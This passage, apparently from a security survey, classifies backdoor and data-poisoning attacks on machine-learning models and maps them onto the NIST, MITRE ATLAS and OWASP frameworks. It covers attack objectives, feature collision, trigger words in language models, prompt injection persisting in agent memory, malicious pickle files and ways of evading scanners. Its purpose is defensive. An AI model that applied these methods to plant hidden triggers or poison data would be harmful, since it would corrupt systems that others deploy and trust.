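Persistence is a matter of degree. BadChain's demonstrations could stay in a company's standard prompt for a year or appear in a single conversation. In the second case, calling them a backdoor adds little. The clearest difference between the first and third rows is the trigger. The web page contains an instruction that takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, while the instruction in the memory entry takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

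It seems reasonable to call the saved prompt and the memory entry backdoors in the agent, and to state that the model is clean. This keeps the term's usual meaning of a hidden, conditional behaviour and identifies which component the operator should repair. Under this definition, prompt injection can implant a backdoor. For example, text on a web page might cause an agent to save a note about quarterly refreshes, and the backdoor would remain even if the agent never visited the page again.

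## How backdoors fit into taxonomies of data and model poisoning

Poisoning research began more than a decade before BadNets. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms. The spam filter SpamBayes was another early target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains how an attacker can send the filter spam full of words from legitimate emails. After training on those messages, the filter gives legitimate emails a higher spam score. The attack needs no trigger because the attacker wants the filter to fail on ordinary mail.

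Taxonomies that grew out of this work start from the harm to the model, and a backdoor is only one of the harms they list. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers and distinguish three kinds of poisoning:

- Availability poisoning, which they also call indiscriminate, makes the model less accurate in general.
- Targeted poisoning makes it misread particular inputs that the attacker chose in advance.
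- Backdoor poisoning makes it misread inputs that contain a trigger.

For example, a road-sign network that is 90% accurate might behave like this after each attack:

| Attack | Accuracy on clean photographs | One chosen photograph of a stop sign | Other stop signs with a yellow sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Stop sign | Stop sign |
| Availability poisoning | 60% | Often wrong | Often wrong |
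| Targeted poisoning | 90% | Speed-limit sign | Stop sign |
| Backdoor poisoning | 90% | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign |

### The three objectives

In all three attacks, the victim trains on clean data $\mathcal{D}$ together with poisoned examples $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ stands for the attacker's changes. Training produces the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\, \theta).$$

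The attacker chooses $\delta$ with one of these objectives:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{availability:} \quad & \max_{\delta}\; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^*) \\
\text{targeted:} \quad & \min_{\delta}\; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^*) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \theta^*) \\
\text{backdoor:} \quad & \min_{\delta}\; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^*) + L(\mathcal{V}_t', \theta^*)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of ordinary examples with correct labels. The set $\mathcal{V}_t$ contains the inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify, paired with the wrong labels it should output, so a low loss on this set means the attack succeeds. The prime in $\mathcal{V}_t'$ means that the attacker has added the trigger to these inputs, which is the only difference between the targeted and backdoor objectives.

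Cinà and colleagues also combine the three into a single objective,

$$\max_{\delta}\; \alpha L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^*) - \beta L(\mathcal{V}_t', \theta^*).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives availability poisoning, while $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$ gives backdoor poisoning, or targeted poisoning if the trigger is empty. (The survey prints $\beta = -1$ for attacks that aim at a specific wrong answer. This looks like a slip, because it would raise the loss that the attacker wants to lower.)

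Unlike the objective in Li and colleagues' backdoor survey, this objective has the victim's training determine the weights. It therefore fits an attacker who contributes data, but not one who edits the weights directly.

Few attackers could solve these problems exactly. The standard approach requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need one with a trillion entries. The BadNets attacker avoids this calculation by choosing a sticker and a wrong label. Cinà and colleagues say that ready-made triggers like this take less computation than optimised changes to the data, but may work less well and be easier to detect.

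The objectives also help explain which attackers can use which kind of poisoning. A dishonest company that trains a network for a customer can't usefully lower its accuracy, because the customer would reject it after testing. The company could still reduce availability through "sponge" poisoning, which makes the model slower.

### Poisoning without a trigger

PoisonFrog, an attack by Shafahi and colleagues (2018), shows how targeted poisoning can work even when every training label looks correct. Suppose an attacker wants a network to read one photograph $z$ of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph $x_b$ of a speed-limit sign and calculates an altered version

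$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(z)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2.$$

The function $f$ gives the features that the network's earlier layers extract from an image. The first term moves the altered photograph's features towards those of the stop sign. The second keeps its pixels close to the original, so a person still correctly labels it as a speed-limit sign. Here $\beta$ balances the two terms and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the combined objective. The victim then trains a new final layer on images that include several such photographs, and the network learns to assign that region of feature space to speed-limit signs. Because the features of $z$ lie in the same region, the network labels it as a speed-limit sign too.

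Cinà and colleagues report that this technique, called feature collision, fails completely if the victim's training also changes the earlier layers. They also criticise researchers for often testing such attacks on the exact image used to calculate the poison. A camera would photograph the same stop sign in different light and from a different angle, and the attack might not work on that picture.

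Feature collision can also produce a backdoor. In the Hidden Trigger attack, the attacker alters photographs so that their features match those of images carrying a trigger, rather than those of a single photograph. The trigger isn't visible in the training data, but adding it to an image later causes the intended error. Targeted and backdoor poisoning can therefore use almost the same method.

Goldblum and colleagues make their main division between attacks that change only the training data and attacks that also change inputs during use. They equate the latter with backdoors. This division usually separates backdoor poisoning from the other two kinds, but under it, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' semantic backdoor for cars with racing stripes would count as a training-only attack.

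Subpopulation poisoning is also hard to place. Jagielski and colleagues' attack makes the model misclassify a whole group of inputs, which the attacker defines by shared features or by clustering. If the group is "cars with racing stripes", the attack could produce the same model as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' semantic backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues classify subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, although they describe targeted poisoning as affecting a small number of inputs.

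A practical test for distinguishing a backdoor from targeted poisoning is whether adding one feature to a new input makes the network misclassify it. If painting a racing stripe on any car causes the error, the stripe works as a trigger. A group of inputs found by clustering may have no single feature that anyone could add to another input, in which case an attack on that group is better described as targeted poisoning.

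### NIST's poisoning classes and their identifiers

Vassilev and colleagues base NIST's classification of poisoning on the framework from Cinà and colleagues. NIST's version covers availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and adds model poisoning, in which the attacker directly modifies the model or, in federated learning, sends malicious updates. The first three classes are defined by their effect, but model poisoning is defined by what the attacker changes, and it can produce any of those effects.

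An index assigns each class an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". It lists predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots:

| Class in the index | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 under availability | .013 under availability and integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012 under availability and integrity | – |
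| Targeted poisoning | .024 under integrity | .024 under integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 under integrity | .023 under integrity and privacy |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 under integrity | – |
| Model poisoning | .011 under availability, .026 under integrity, .051 under supply chain | .051 under supply chain |

The index lists "Data poisoning" with the same identifier as the chapter on availability poisoning, so that term is broader than the attacks the chapter describes.

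The index's 15 entries for poisoning use only eight identifiers and six names. Vassilev and colleagues explain that some classes appear more than once because the same technique can serve different goals. Backdoor poisoning, for example, has the identifier .023 under both integrity and privacy, since a trigger might make an assistant give false answers or send a user's files to the attacker. But model poisoning has a different identifier under each heading, and one of those headings, supply chain, describes how the attack reaches the victim rather than the attacker's goal.

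An attack can therefore have several correct identifiers. Suppose a company downloads a chatbot whose publisher has planted a trigger that makes it leak customer data. This attack is both model poisoning through the supply chain (.051) and backdoor poisoning (.023). If a federated-learning client sends an update that gives an image classifier a backdoor, the attack fits both .026 and .023. Adding up the incidents under each identifier would count each of these attacks twice.

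Counting only .023 could miss backdoors that others recorded as model poisoning, but adding every model poisoning case would include attacks with no trigger. One such attack is the Dropout Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues put under supply-chain model poisoning. The attacker manipulates the random numbers used in training so that the network performs worse on certain classes.

An average success rate for "model poisoning" would similarly combine two measurements with opposite requirements. An attack under .011 succeeds when the model's general accuracy falls, whereas a backdoor under .026 should leave it almost unchanged. A useful record would count each attack once and list its identifiers, the type of system and the attacker's goal separately.

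NIST wants people to build on the index. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the index allows precise references to attacks and makes it easier for companies to develop products that check compliance. A product that tested only for .023 might miss a backdoor that its users had recorded under .026.

The index also has gaps. NIST's text describes poisoning a language model so that a trigger word makes it answer harmful requests, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack. This seems to belong under misuse, the heading for attacks that bypass a developer's restrictions, but the index lists only prompt injection there. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* does describe data poisoning as part of the misuse class.

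NIST (2025) released the taxonomy in March 2025 and planned to update it annually, but as of autumn 2026 the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues still shows that edition. NIST replaced the file in April 2025 to correct author affiliations and the text descriptions of figures. In June 2025 it reported an error on the first page of the index and said it might correct the error in a future edition. NIST's list of potential updates is worth checking before building software around the identifiers.

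### Where poisoning and backdoors overlap

The relationship between the two families can be drawn as two overlapping circles, one for data poisoning and one for backdoor attacks:

- In the overlap is BadNets, which uses poisoned images to implant a backdoor.
- Only in the data-poisoning circle is PoisonFrog, which makes the network misread a chosen photograph without any trigger.
- Only in the backdoor circle is ImpNet, in which a malicious compiler adds the backdoor after clean training.

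The Dropout Attack is outside both circles, because it uses neither poisoned data nor a trigger.

If the first circle includes model poisoning in NIST's sense, it covers far more of the backdoor circle. Handcrafted weights move into the overlap because the attacker modifies a trained model. ImpNet probably does too, since Vassilev and colleagues count malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as model poisoning. They also discuss architectural backdoors under backdoor poisoning, even though these can survive when the victim trains the network from scratch on clean data. The Dropout Attack now also counts as poisoning, but it still isn't a backdoor.

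The Targeted Bit Trojan, which flips bits in a running model's memory, is harder to classify. NIST defines poisoning broadly as an attack during training, which would exclude it, but also describes model poisoning as an attempt to modify the trained model directly, which the bit flips do.

Goldblum and colleagues use "model poisoning" more narrowly than NIST, to mean federated-learning participants manipulating their own models or updates. NIST's definition would include a hand-edited model from an online repository, but theirs would not. A claim that most backdoors are, or aren't, a form of poisoning is therefore unclear unless it specifies a definition.

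The same attack can appear under different headings in different taxonomies. Liu and colleagues' 2018 attack starts with a trained network, generates artificial images from it, adds a trigger to them and retrains a few layers. Cinà and colleagues list it under backdoor poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under model poisoning, and Goldblum and colleagues put it among backdoor attacks that exploit a particular model.

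### Starting from the harm or from the backdoor

A poisoning taxonomy is more useful than a backdoor taxonomy for someone who manages a dataset. An outside contributor could use a few hundred images either to plant a backdoor or to make the model misclassify one photograph. Li and colleagues' backdoor survey excludes the second attack because it has no trigger, so a curator who relied on that survey alone could overlook it.

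Poisoning taxonomies also make it easier to compare how much data each kind of attack requires. Cinà and colleagues note that clean-label attacks on the general accuracy of deep networks assume the attacker controls a large share of the training set, sometimes nearly all of it. They consider it an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage these networks in practice. Backdoors can need much less data, as the face-recognition attack with a poisoning rate of about 0.01% showed. A contributor who controls 1% of a dataset could therefore probably do more harm by planting a backdoor than by trying to lower the model's general accuracy.

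However, the survey's scale for these budgets is coarse. Its lowest band covers everything up to 10% of the training set, so it would include both BadNets with 10% poisoned images and Souly and colleagues' attack on their largest language model, where the poisoned share was about 60,000 times smaller.

Attacks on weights and architecture fit less well into a scheme built around data. Goldblum and colleagues mention Tang and colleagues' attack, which adds a module to the network, but say that it "falls outside the standard threat model" because it changes the network's architecture. Excluding it is reasonable in a survey of dataset security, but a company that downloads finished models will find a better starting point in a backdoor taxonomy that covers tampering with them, such as Gao and colleagues'.

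The known real-world cases of poisoning are a reason not to rely on a backdoor taxonomy alone. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues list three, and describe none of them as involving a trigger: users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive messages, senders tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and people submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware family.

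## How backdoors map onto MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and supply-chain frameworks

Many security teams classify incidents using ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, or one of the top-ten lists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. They rarely use the categories in academic surveys. ATLAS and the OWASP lists cover backdoors but are not organised around them.

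ATLAS breaks an attack into steps, whereas surveys classify the attack as a whole. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques and of ways to counter them. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, such as gaining or keeping access to a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. OWASP's lists rank risks to organisations that build applications.

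As a result, one backdoor becomes several entries. Suppose an attacker wants a network to read stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs, and the victim trains on a dataset that lists web addresses of labelled images. In ATLAS, the attack could look like this:

1. Domains (AML.T0008.002): the attacker buys an expired web domain that hosts some of the images labelled "speed limit".
2. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000): the attacker replaces those images with photographs of stop signs that carry the sticker.
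3. AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002): the victim downloads the images.
4. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020): the victim trains on them.
5. Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004): the attacker puts a sticker on a real stop sign.

The first four steps could also be part of an attack without a trigger, such as one that makes the network worse at reading signs in general. If a team recorded only how the attacker got in, its record would not show that the attack was a backdoor.

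### The ATLAS entries

MITRE gives each technique a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that research has shown it can work, "Demonstrated" that somebody has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for July 2026, has these entries close to backdoors:

| Technique | What it covers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise | Getting in through the hardware, data, software or models that a victim obtains from others | Realized |
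| T0018 Manipulate AI Model | Changing a model file or the components bundled with it | Realized |
| T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Changing weights, either directly or by interfering with training | Demonstrated |
| T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | Adding or removing layers or processing steps | Demonstrated |
| T0018.002 Embed Malware | Putting malicious code in a model file | Realized |
| T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Changing chat templates and other logic that assembles the model's input | Demonstrated |
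| T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Changing training examples, labels, feedback or the way data are collected | Realized |
| T0115.000 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Releasing a poisoned dataset for others to use | Demonstrated |
| T0115.001 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Releasing a poisoned model for others to use | Realized |
| T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adding a trigger to an input while the model is in use | Demonstrated |

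MITRE rates Manipulate AI Model as Realized, but this is not evidence that attackers have used backdoors in weights, because only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that rating. MITRE also rates its entry for published models as Realized, but that entry covers files with malicious code as well as files with altered weights.

MITRE rates the supply-chain sub-techniques for data, software, models and agent tools as Realized, the one for container registries (stores of packaged software) as Demonstrated, and the one for hardware as Feasible. In its definition of the supply-chain technique, MITRE adds that an attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to complete the attack. Many backdoors require this because somebody still has to get the trigger to the model.

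Manipulate AI Model was formerly called Backdoor ML Model, and Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* still refers to "Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model". The renaming is hard to date exactly because the data file records when MITRE created and last changed each entry, but not its former names. It probably happened around April 2025. Technique names still contain "ML" instead of "AI" in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy of the catalogue from November 2024, and on 9 April 2025 MITRE created Embed Malware, which would have been an odd fit under a heading about backdoors.

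MITRE also widened the scope of the entry. An earlier definition in *Manipulate AI Model* covered changes to weights, changes to architecture and malware that runs when the model loads. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added prompt-construction logic, which gives malicious chat templates a category of their own. Under the current definition, a manipulated model may behave as expected while "activating malicious behavior only for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". This describes a backdoor without using the word, so someone who searches the catalogue for "backdoor" could miss the entry, although it is the broadest one on the subject.

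MITRE rewrote the data-poisoning technique on the same day and renamed it from Poison Training Data to Training Data Poisoning. The older text treated all poisoning as planting a weakness that an input with a backdoor trigger later activates. The new text lists backdoors as one possible result, alongside targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour and a general loss of performance. This brings ATLAS closer to Cinà and colleagues' division of poisoning into availability, targeted and backdoor attacks.

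MITRE also replaced the separate entries for publishing poisoned datasets (T0019) and poisoned models (T0058) at the end of July, grouping both under T0115. An incident report from 2025 may therefore contain codes that are no longer in the catalogue.

MITRE defines the ATLAS technique Insert Backdoor Trigger as adding "a perceptual trigger into inference data" and lists it only for predictive systems such as classifiers. A secret word typed into a chatbot therefore has no exact equivalent in ATLAS. The closest entry is a form of prompt injection activated by a user's action or an event (T0051.002), but its malicious instructions are in text the model reads, not in the model's weights. The definition of Insert Backdoor Trigger also assumes that the attacker adds the trigger. If the trigger is a date or a racing stripe on somebody else's car, the attacker adds nothing, so there is no step to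 record in ATLAS.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models has two entries relevant to backdoors. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers third-party models, data and adapters, which attackers may have tampered with or poisoned. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with the data used for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (turning text into lists of numbers that a program can search). A downloaded model with a backdoor belongs under both entries.

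The second entry is broader than its opening definition. It mentions backdoors that leave a model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears, and says attackers could use them to steal data or bypass a login check. It also mentions malware that runs when somebody loads a model, and a case with no attacker, in which users accidentally reveal private information that later appears in the model's answers. OWASP calls data poisoning an integrity attack, whereas Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability as well in the NIST index.

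The numbers in these lists are ranks, so they change with each edition. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition 3 August 2026. Comparing the order reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* with the 2025 list and with the original one, reproduced in OWASP's *LLM05*, shows the problem:

| Number | Original list | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
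| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |

"LLM04" without a year could mean any of three unrelated risks. What the entries cover has changed too. According to Invicti, a company that sells security-testing software, the 2026 poisoning entry also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, and the supply-chain entry includes failures of trust in the files a developer downloads.

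A risk's rank in the OWASP list doesn't show how often it occurs. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' opinions with data on thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always agree. Prompt injection ranked first again despite relatively few recorded incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Poisoning ranked fifth, but that category includes attacks with and without triggers, so readers can infer little about backdoors from its rank.

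Backdoored image classifiers fit OWASP's separate machine learning list better than its list for language models, where they don't belong. The machine learning list has different entries for data poisoning (ML02), supply-chain attacks (ML06), transfer learning attacks (ML07) and model poisoning (ML10). It is only a draft (version 0.3), and the reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes it as dormant.

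OWASP (2025) published another list, for agents, in December 2025. ASI04 covers the agentic supply chain, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or other agents. ASI06 covers poisoned memory and context. OWASP says that memory poisoning can change an agent's behaviour long after the first interaction. This delayed effect makes some poisoned memories resemble backdoors.

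Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, is closer to the academic surveys. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* separates data poisoning, tampering with a model inside the developer's environment, and tampering with a model before the developer obtains it. It places agent backdoors under these headings instead of creating a new one.

### Five attacks in three frameworks

The table below lists framework codes for five attacks on a system built around a language model. NIST codes omit the prefix "NISTAML", and ATLAS codes omit "AML". OWASP codes use the 2025 numbers where possible. The assignments follow the frameworks' definitions, but another analyst might reasonably assign some codes differently.

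| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | Several: .013, .023 | Several: T0115.000, T0010.002, T0020 | Several: LLM03:2025, LLM04:2025 |
| Backdoored published weights | Several: .023, .051 | Several: T0018.000, T0115.001, T0010.003 | Several: LLM03:2025, LLM04:2025 |
| Altered training code | .023 | Several: T0010.001, T0018.000 | Several: LLM03:2025, LLM04:2025 |
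| Compiler insertion | No good entry; nearest is .051 | T0010.001 for delivery; no good entry for the change to the model, nearest is T0018.001 | No good entry; nearest is LLM03:2025 |
| Poisoned agent memory | .015 | Several: T0051.001, T0080.000 | Several: ASI06, LLM01:2026 |

The first three attacks have the same OWASP codes, although a victim would look for evidence in the dataset, the model file and the training library respectively. That is acceptable in a list meant to help a company set priorities, but an incident investigator would need to record more than the codes.

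NIST's .023, backdoor poisoning, also appears in the first three rows. It correctly identifies each attack as producing a backdoor, but it doesn't show when an attack came through training code. ATLAS separates all three attacks because it has different entries for compromised data, models and software. Its Poison AI Model entry covers "otherwise interfering" with training, so it includes Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss calculation.

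Compiler insertion, as in ImpNet, fits ATLAS worst. T0010.001, which covers compromised AI software, can describe how the malicious compiler reached the victim. The closest entry for what the compiler then does is Modify AI Model Architecture, which mentions adding operations or a second network to a model. But that entry describes an attacker changing the architecture directly, whereas a malicious compiler adds the backdoor during compilation, so a defender who inspected the architecture beforehand would find nothing wrong.

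The codes for agent memory reflect the earlier disagreement about whether a poisoned memory is a backdoor. NIST's .015 covers indirect prompt injection and does not specify persistence or a trigger. ATLAS has separate codes for the injection and the poisoned memory, so an analyst can record that a malicious web page planted an instruction that stayed in memory. In OWASP's lists, an analyst could choose the agentic entry or the 2026 entry for prompt injection, which now includes memory persistence.

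OWASP is trying to make such translations easier. Its 2026 edition has more mappings to NIST, ATLAS and CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses), and a separate OWASP guide connects its advice with other frameworks. But a mapping between two codes can't recover a distinction that one of them doesn't make. For example, a company that has recorded only LLM04:2025 can't use a mapping to find out whether the model had a trigger.

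### Malicious code in a model file

Security engineers used "backdoor" to mean any hidden way into a computer long before BadNets. A "backdoored model" can therefore mean either a model file that contains malicious code or a model that has learned to respond to a trigger.

Many models circulate as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and these instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. An attacker can add such a call to a model file. When a user loads the file, Python runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions. The code can then steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker before the model makes any predictions. The attacker may leave the weights unchanged, in which case the model's accuracy won't change either.

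A learned backdoor can cause harm only through the model's predictions, text or tool calls, not when the file is loaded. Switching to a format that stores only weights and metadata, such as safetensors, prevents attacks that run code on loading, but it doesn't affect a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights.

Scanners for malicious files look for dangerous calls, but attackers have found ways around them. In one technique MITRE describes, the attacker damages the file so that a scanner can't read all of it. Python runs the file's instructions in order, so malicious code at the beginning can run before loading fails. MITRE rates this technique as Realized.

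An attacker who controls a model file could combine the two kinds of attack by adding malicious code and altering the weights. Malicious chat templates fall between the two. The harm comes through the model's answers, as with a learned backdoor, but its cause is readable logic in the file. MITRE's current definition of unsafe AI artifacts allows for this, because it doesn't require an attacker to exploit a software flaw. The file can instead misuse features that the software supports on purpose.

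OWASP puts malicious pickle files and learned backdoors in the same entry. This may be useful as a warning to people who download models, but it makes the incident record hard to interpret. For example, the entry's reading list includes a report by the security company JFrog on malicious Hugging Face models with a "silent backdoor". That backdoor is code that gives an attacker access to the computer of whoever loads the model, not a hidden trigger.

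### What attackers have been caught doing

Most of the documented incidents involve malicious code or instructions in software. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly build of PyTorch could receive a malicious package that had the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies and stole data from their computers. This counts as an AI supply-chain compromise under ATLAS, although the attacker didn't need to change a model.

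Newer examples involve agent tools. The security company Koi reported a malicious tool server, which it called the "Postmark backdoor", that gave an attacker a copy of every email users' agents sent through it, with no secret trigger. In another case, an attacker got malicious instructions into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. MITRE cites this case under compromised AI software, while OWASP uses it as an example of tool misuse. Anyone comparing the two frameworks' incident counts would need to account for this overlap.

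There is much less evidence of learned backdoors in real attacks. Training Data Poisoning has a Realized rating, but poisoning can happen without a trigger, as it did with Tay. The ATLAS entries closest to a learned backdoor, Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger, are rated only Demonstrated.

PoisonGPT, which also appears on OWASP's reading list, was a demonstration, though it can sound like a real attack when people retell it. Researchers at the company Mithril Security edited a language model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. They did this to demonstrate that someone could distribute an edited model through a public repository. The model gave the false answer whenever somebody asked the relevant question, so whether it counts as a backdoor depends on whether a topic can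 be a trigger.

Trend Micro contributed an ATLAS case study, AML.CS0028, in which an attacker reaches a model's development pipeline through cloud and container systems. The company says the study is based on a "real-world scenario", but describes how a compromise could poison the pipeline, so it seems to describe a realistic route rather than a confirmed backdoor. Trend Micro also says MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, which is too few to show how common any technique is.

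None of these cases shows an attacker activating a learned backdoor against a victim. Nor do the suspicious architectures that scanners have flagged on Hugging Face, for which Childress and colleagues found no publicly demonstrated trigger. Such attacks could still have occurred unnoticed. A scanner can find the command in a malicious pickle file, and an analyst can read it, but a learned backdoor may show no sign until somebody supplies the trigger. Even then, the model's error could come from a natural backdoor or a shortcut in the data.

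A convincing report of a real learned backdoor would need a trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour, a comparison showing that similar clean models don't respond to it that way, and evidence of who tampered with the data or the model. Reports of malicious code need much less evidence, because the attacker's aim is usually clear from the code.

### What signatures and provenance can prove

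Software companies have faced supply-chain attacks for years, and some of their tools now extend to models. The simplest is the digital signature, which publishers use to protect files, though Goldwasser and colleagues used it to build a backdoor. The publisher signs a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and users check the hash of their downloaded copy against the signature. If the check succeeds, the file is almost certainly the one the key holder signed. This protects against some real attacks, such as one MITRE describes in which attackers take over the name of a deleted account on a model repository, so that programs still using the old address download the attackers' file. The attackers can't sign the replacement without the original publisher's key.

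But the check depends only on the bytes in the file, not on how the model behaves. If a publisher trains a road-sign network on poisoned photographs and then signs it, the signature is valid whether or not the publisher knows about the backdoor. OWASP's advice to save checksums of the approved weights after training has the same limit. The checksums would reveal a later change to the file, but not a backdoor implanted during training, because the approved weights already contain it.

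A signature also covers only the file that was signed. Quantising or compiling a model produces a new file that needs its own signature, and a malicious compiler may have tampered with that file before it is signed. Flipping bits in a running server's memory doesn't change the signed file on disk. The model's signature doesn't cover an agent's memory either, since that memory changes constantly and isn't part of the model file.

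Provenance records try to cover the steps before signing. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for recording how someone built a piece of software. Its build levels set increasingly strict conditions:

- Level 1: a record exists of what was built, by which process and from which main inputs.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates the record and signs it, which makes it harder to forge.
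- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the build itself.

For a neural network, the "build" is the training run. A good record might name the training program, the dataset and the service that ran the training. It could expose a company that secretly used a different dataset, unless the company also controlled the service that wrote the record. A higher SLSA level makes the record more trustworthy, but even an accurate record would not reveal that the named dataset contained stop signs with stickers.

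Training is also harder to check than compiling ordinary software. An independent team can rebuild some programs and compare the results bit by bit. But two honest training runs often give slightly different weights, because of random choices and small differences in how parallel processors add numbers. A mismatch therefore isn't evidence of tampering unless the developer has made the run exactly repeatable. This makes it harder to detect attacks such as Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoor, which changes only the random numbers used in training.

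A bill of materials is an inventory of everything in a product. For a model, it might list the base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries, with their versions and hashes. CycloneDX, an OWASP format, has a version for machine learning. OWASP's supply-chain entry, which coky-t translated into Japanese as *LLM03:2025 サプライチェーン (Supply Chain)*, recommends keeping a signed, up-to-date inventory so that nobody can tamper with deployed packages unnoticed. It describes such inventories for AI as an emerging field.

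An inventory is most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete inventories can find every model it trained on that dataset and every adapter built on those models. It can't discover the poisoning from the inventory alone. An inventory may also leave out the component that matters, such as the chat template or the compiler.

*Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends tracking provenance to protect the integrity of data and to show where models came from. In supply-chain security, a file has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission. In NIST's taxonomy, a backdoor violates integrity because it makes the model give wrong results. A signed model that nobody has tampered with can therefore still contain a backdoor and lack integrity in NIST's sense.

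MITRE ATLAS lists checks on a model's origin separately from tests of its behaviour. Code signing (M0013) and checksums (M0014) are meant to detect unauthorised changes, while Validate AI Model (M0008) recommends testing for backdoor triggers. A company that has completed the first two has established where its model came from, but still has to find out how it behaves.

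## What each class implies for the defender

A company that wants to test a model for backdoors can examine the training data, the finished model or the inputs that arrive during use. It rarely has access to all three, and which ones it can examine depends largely on how the attack reached it. Gao and colleagues therefore match their six attack surfaces to types of defence. A practical classification of attacks should help a defender choose between these defences.

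### Types of defence

Gao and colleagues distinguish four types:

- Blind removal changes the model or its inputs without first checking for a backdoor. Fine-pruning works this way.
- Offline inspection examines the training data or the finished model before anyone uses it.
- Online inspection watches the inputs or the model's internal activity during use. STRIP, which mixes each input with clean images, is an example.
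- Removal after detection repairs a model in which an inspection has found a backdoor.

Blind removal avoids detection, which is difficult, but it can make clean models less accurate. One method makes several noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. It restored the correct answer for about 90% of triggered MNIST digits but only about 50% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and it reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

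Activation clustering inspects training data for poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset, records the activity in its last hidden layer for each example, and splits the examples of each class into two groups. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group. The procedure always produces two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender also has to measure how far apart they are.

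To remove a backdoor after detecting it, the defender can delete the poisoned examples and train again, or retrain the model on triggered inputs with correct labels. The second option requires reconstructing the trigger, and the reconstruction often differs from the real trigger. In one CIFAR-10 test, the original trigger still worked about half the time in the worst case after this retraining. Retraining with many variants of the trigger cut this to 9.1%, but the defender had to know the trigger's size and shape in advance.

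### Matching defences to attack surfaces

Gao and colleagues list these potential defences for each attack surface. Removal after detection is not in the list because it depends on an inspection finding something first.

| Attack surface | Blind removal | Offline inspection | Online inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | – | Model | Model and inputs |
| Outsourcing | Yes | Model | Model and inputs |
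| Pretrained | Yes | Model | Model and inputs |
| Data collection | – | Training data | Model and inputs |
| Collaborative learning | – | Model, if the method needs no data | – |
| Post-deployment | – | – | Model and inputs |

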